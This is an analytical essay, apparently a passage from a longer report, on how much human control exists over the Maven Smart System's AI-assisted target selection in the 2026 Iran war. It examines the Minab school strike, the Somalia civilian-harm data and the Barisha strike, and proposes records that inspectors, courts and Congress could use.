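GAO could correct the official account of the Black Hawk shootdown because it had the orders, the recordings and the witnesses. The public has much less evidence about who decides in the composite AI systems that armed forces use today. One such system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used to select targets in Iran in 2026. Officials have testified about it, and reporters have followed it closely.

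### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than people could watch. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gives the official history. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days looking for small signs of a threat, and engineers wanted models to search the video and alert analysts to anything of interest. The models worked, but analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens, so the project grew into a single platform for data, models and planning. This platform, the Maven Smart System, is built by the data company Palantir. It has more than 50,000 users, and its information reaches decision-makers up to the president.

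*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes Maven as software that combines data from drones, radar and satellites and detects objects in it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel.

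| Stage | What software does | What people must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Merges it automatically | Not stated |
| Detect objects | Image-recognition models flag them | Analysts were originally meant to examine the flags; current practice not stated |
| Select and rank targets | Suggests targets and priorities | Not stated |
| Choose weapons | Helps with the choice | Not stated |
| Decide to strike | Officials describe no automated decision | A person makes the final decision, according to officials |

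The stage of selecting and ranking targets matters most here. A person who chooses from a ranked list has less control than one who also decides what goes on the list. These accounts don't specify at which stage people first check a target.

They also don't specify how long anyone has to look at a target. Stanley says that Maven cut targeting from days to seconds, and that coordinating targets in Central Command's region now takes hours instead of weeks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that strike planning now takes minutes instead of hours or days. These figures presumably measure different parts of the process, and none measures how long a person spends looking at a target.

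The total number of strikes doesn't settle this either. Stanley told Congress that Maven helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each target needed one approval and each approver worked twelve hours a day, two approvers would have had about four minutes per target, and twenty would have had about forty. A commander could also have approved many targets together, or months before the war.

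### The official position and the September hearing

At a House hearing in May 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs asked Stanley which policy keeps people responsible for decisions that Maven informs. She pointed out that Directive 3000.09 covers individual weapon systems, while Maven comes earlier in the process. According to the transcript, Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, Stanley answered that the rules on lethal force are much older than AI and that operational commanders are responsible, but did not name a particular rule. Stanley also said that the AI office looks at the risk of civilian harm every day but that other offices are responsible for reducing it.

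There is a good case for Stanley's answer. A commander must make sure that a target is military whether an analyst or a model proposed it, and a rule that mentions no technology will not go out of date. But a general duty to check does not establish how many targets one person can check in an hour or what evidence from the model that person must see, and an organisation that speeds up targeting has to decide both.

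The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, which holds the figures on how long its officers take to decide. The warning is reasonable, but the public cannot yet check it against data on Maven.

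Both sides could be right. Under the evacuation desk's original rules, every launch needs P3's approval, but on a busy night P3 would reject only 36 of every 100 faulty proposals.

Members of Congress disagree about how much reassurance they need. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. As the headline indicates, other senior members lacked information about how AI was being used.

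### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 students and staff, according to ProPublica. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. A US military investigation reached that conclusion in its preliminary findings, two American officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. By early July the administration had neither directly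 accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings, according to an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Investigators believe officers at Central Command produced the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by TRT World. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built to separate them between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited in Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

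An analyst had apparently recorded the change years before the strike, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

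The role of AI is less clear. Maven was used in the campaign, but that does not prove it selected the school. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Other reporters have also written about Maven's part, but the Pentagon has not published a finding that settles the question.

It may also be wrong to divide the blame between humans and AI. Maven could have suggested the site because of an old database entry, or a person could have picked it from an old list and used Maven only to plan the strike. Either way, the person who approved it could have seen a consistent record of a naval base. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. P3 has the same problem with the misheard radio call.

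How the school came to be targeted still matters for preventing another such strike. If a model suggested it, the Pentagon needs to test how the model handles old data. If the school was simply on a list, a better remedy would be to automatically remove targets that no one has rechecked recently. Both measures would probably help the headquarters.

If the final approver alone took the blame, that officer might be in a moral crumple zone. Judging whether this was so would require an account of what the officer knew and could do.

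The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay since then to a need to examine the failures further. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The delay may be political, but it isn't evidence of what the inquiry found about Maven.

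### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

Stanley told Congress that people and AI together make faster and better decisions, and so keep harm to civilians as low as possible. Shabibi looked for signs of this in Somalia in an analysis published in November 2026. The US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. By then, the US military had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade.

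Shabibi finds that civilian harm rose with Maven's introduction and no evidence that Maven reduced it. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Both headlines describe timing, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of strikes with and without Maven. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified.

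In March 2017 President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths with or without AI. Total deaths can also rise because there are more strikes. In an invented example, 20 strikes kill 10 civilians before Maven and 60 strikes kill 24 afterwards. Deaths more than double, but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Dividing deaths by the number of strikes doesn't solve the problem. If Maven found more targets and so led to more strikes, the extra deaths would be partly its effect, and the lower rate per strike would hide them. The analysis therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from the other changes. It fairly challenges anyone who claims that Maven made targeting safer to show it, but it does not establish that Maven made targeting more dangerous.

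An analyst with the classified records could compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest cases.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. American special forces were raiding the home of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a vehicle the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

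NPR sued for the Pentagon's secret report on the strike and obtained a redacted copy, which showed that troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the attack (Michigan Public, 2023). The Pentagon offered no evidence that the men were combatants beyond the troops' "split-second assessment". Maven's role became public only through Manson's book.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was inside, and the commander had very little time to find out. An accurate model can therefore contribute to a wrongful death if it presents people with a decision they have no time to make properly.

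### The decision record for a Maven-assisted strike

Here is the decision record that the headquarters uses at the evacuation desk, filled in for strikes in Iran. "Not stated" means that Stanley's testimony and Cooper's remark do not cover the point. Most entries for Minab are based on press reports.

| Field | Strikes using Maven | The Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to strike a target | Whether to strike the site in Minab |
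| Role | "Operational commanders"; no post named | Central Command officers reportedly produced the coordinates; approver not named |
| Source of authority | Existing rules on lethal force; none named | No official finding published |
| Model outputs seen | Not stated | No official finding published |
| Other information | Not stated | Outdated intelligence, reportedly |
| Time available | Not stated | No official finding published |
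| Options | Not stated | No official finding published |
| Default on silence | Presumably no strike | The same, presumably |
| Who is accountable | Commanders, in general | Nobody named |

The record also needs a separate row for the earlier decision about whether a site still belongs on the target list. The Washington Post reported that the school was on such a list, according to ProPublica. If so, the default on silence at that stage was dangerous, because an old entry stayed valid when nobody checked it. The delay in A2 is similar, because a casualty waits unless someone steps in. Requiring human approval at the end of the process would not change the default for the target list.

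The unstated entries are gaps in public knowledge, and the Pentagon may have answers to all of them. It may also have architecture views of Maven. Stanley says that Maven is becoming a *program of record*, meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget. The department's interoperability rules would then probably require some DoDAF content from it. Outsiders have no basis for assuming either that those views exist and hide something or that nobody drew them.

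### What "a human approved it" leaves open

How much a person decides when approving a strike depends on what the software has already ruled out. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects and shows an officer the top 50. The officer can reject any of the 50 but can't see that a more urgent threat ranked 51st. The officer may also see one recommended weapon, but not a smaller one that would have spared the building next door. Waiting a day for new satellite pictures might not appear as an option.

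The logged approval also doesn't show what the person saw. One officer might see only coordinates and the words "naval base", while another might see this month's satellite picture, the date when someone last verified the site, and every nearby school. The log would record the same approval for both. In a letter of 12 March quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked at what point people review AI output, whether Maven identified the school, and whether a person verified the target.

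Time also limits what an approver can check. An officer who has an hour and a second analyst can ask for the older pictures, but one who has thirty seconds can only judge whether the proposal looks normal. At Minab, the record could have looked normal for years, so a longer look at it would not have helped much. The approver would have needed better information as well as more time.

Human approval is still useful, because an officer who knows that a site is a school can stop the strike. But "a human approved it" covers only the role field. The public would also need the entries for model outputs, options and time to judge how useful the approval was.

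### Secrecy, inspectors and courts

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew which vehicles Maven fails to recognise would use those vehicles. Publishing the exact time allowed for approval could help an enemy move launchers before a strike. Details of the data could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. An inquiry may also need secrecy to protect witnesses and officers who could face charges.

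These reasons do not justify keeping the same details from an inspector with a security clearance. For a single strike, the inspector could ask for:

- the target's entry in every database, with the date someone last verified it
- a copy of what was on the approver's screen
- the time between opening the proposal and approving it, and the number of other proposals that hour
- the alternatives that the software ranked lower or left out
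- the version of each model and the name of whoever set its thresholds
- the names of everyone who could still have stopped the strike after the approval

The inspector should also review a random sample of approved and rejected targets, not only the strikes that went wrong, to see how often people disagree with the software. A trial exercise could include a school with an outdated label to measure how many officers notice the error.

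Inspectors can already get some evidence of this kind. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's efforts to protect civilians as largely "inactive", according to The Intercept (2026). But inspectors depend on existing records. The Intercept (2026) also reported that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk from 40 staff to nine and scrapped a database of civilian harm. Without such a database, it would be harder to tell whether strikes that used Maven killed more civilians than others.

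Courts can help too, as NPR's lawsuit over the Barisha report shows. A freedom-of-information suit can only produce existing records, and judges usually let the government withhold properly classified parts. A court trying a case about a strike may be able to examine secret evidence in a closed session. It could then ask the approving officer what the screen showed, which publicly released documents are unlikely to establish.

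Congress can question officials in public and in private. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what it should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent want an unclassified account of the Minab strike. Such an account could report when someone last verified the target, whether Maven suggested it, and what rank of officer approved it, without describing the sensors or the models' weaknesses.
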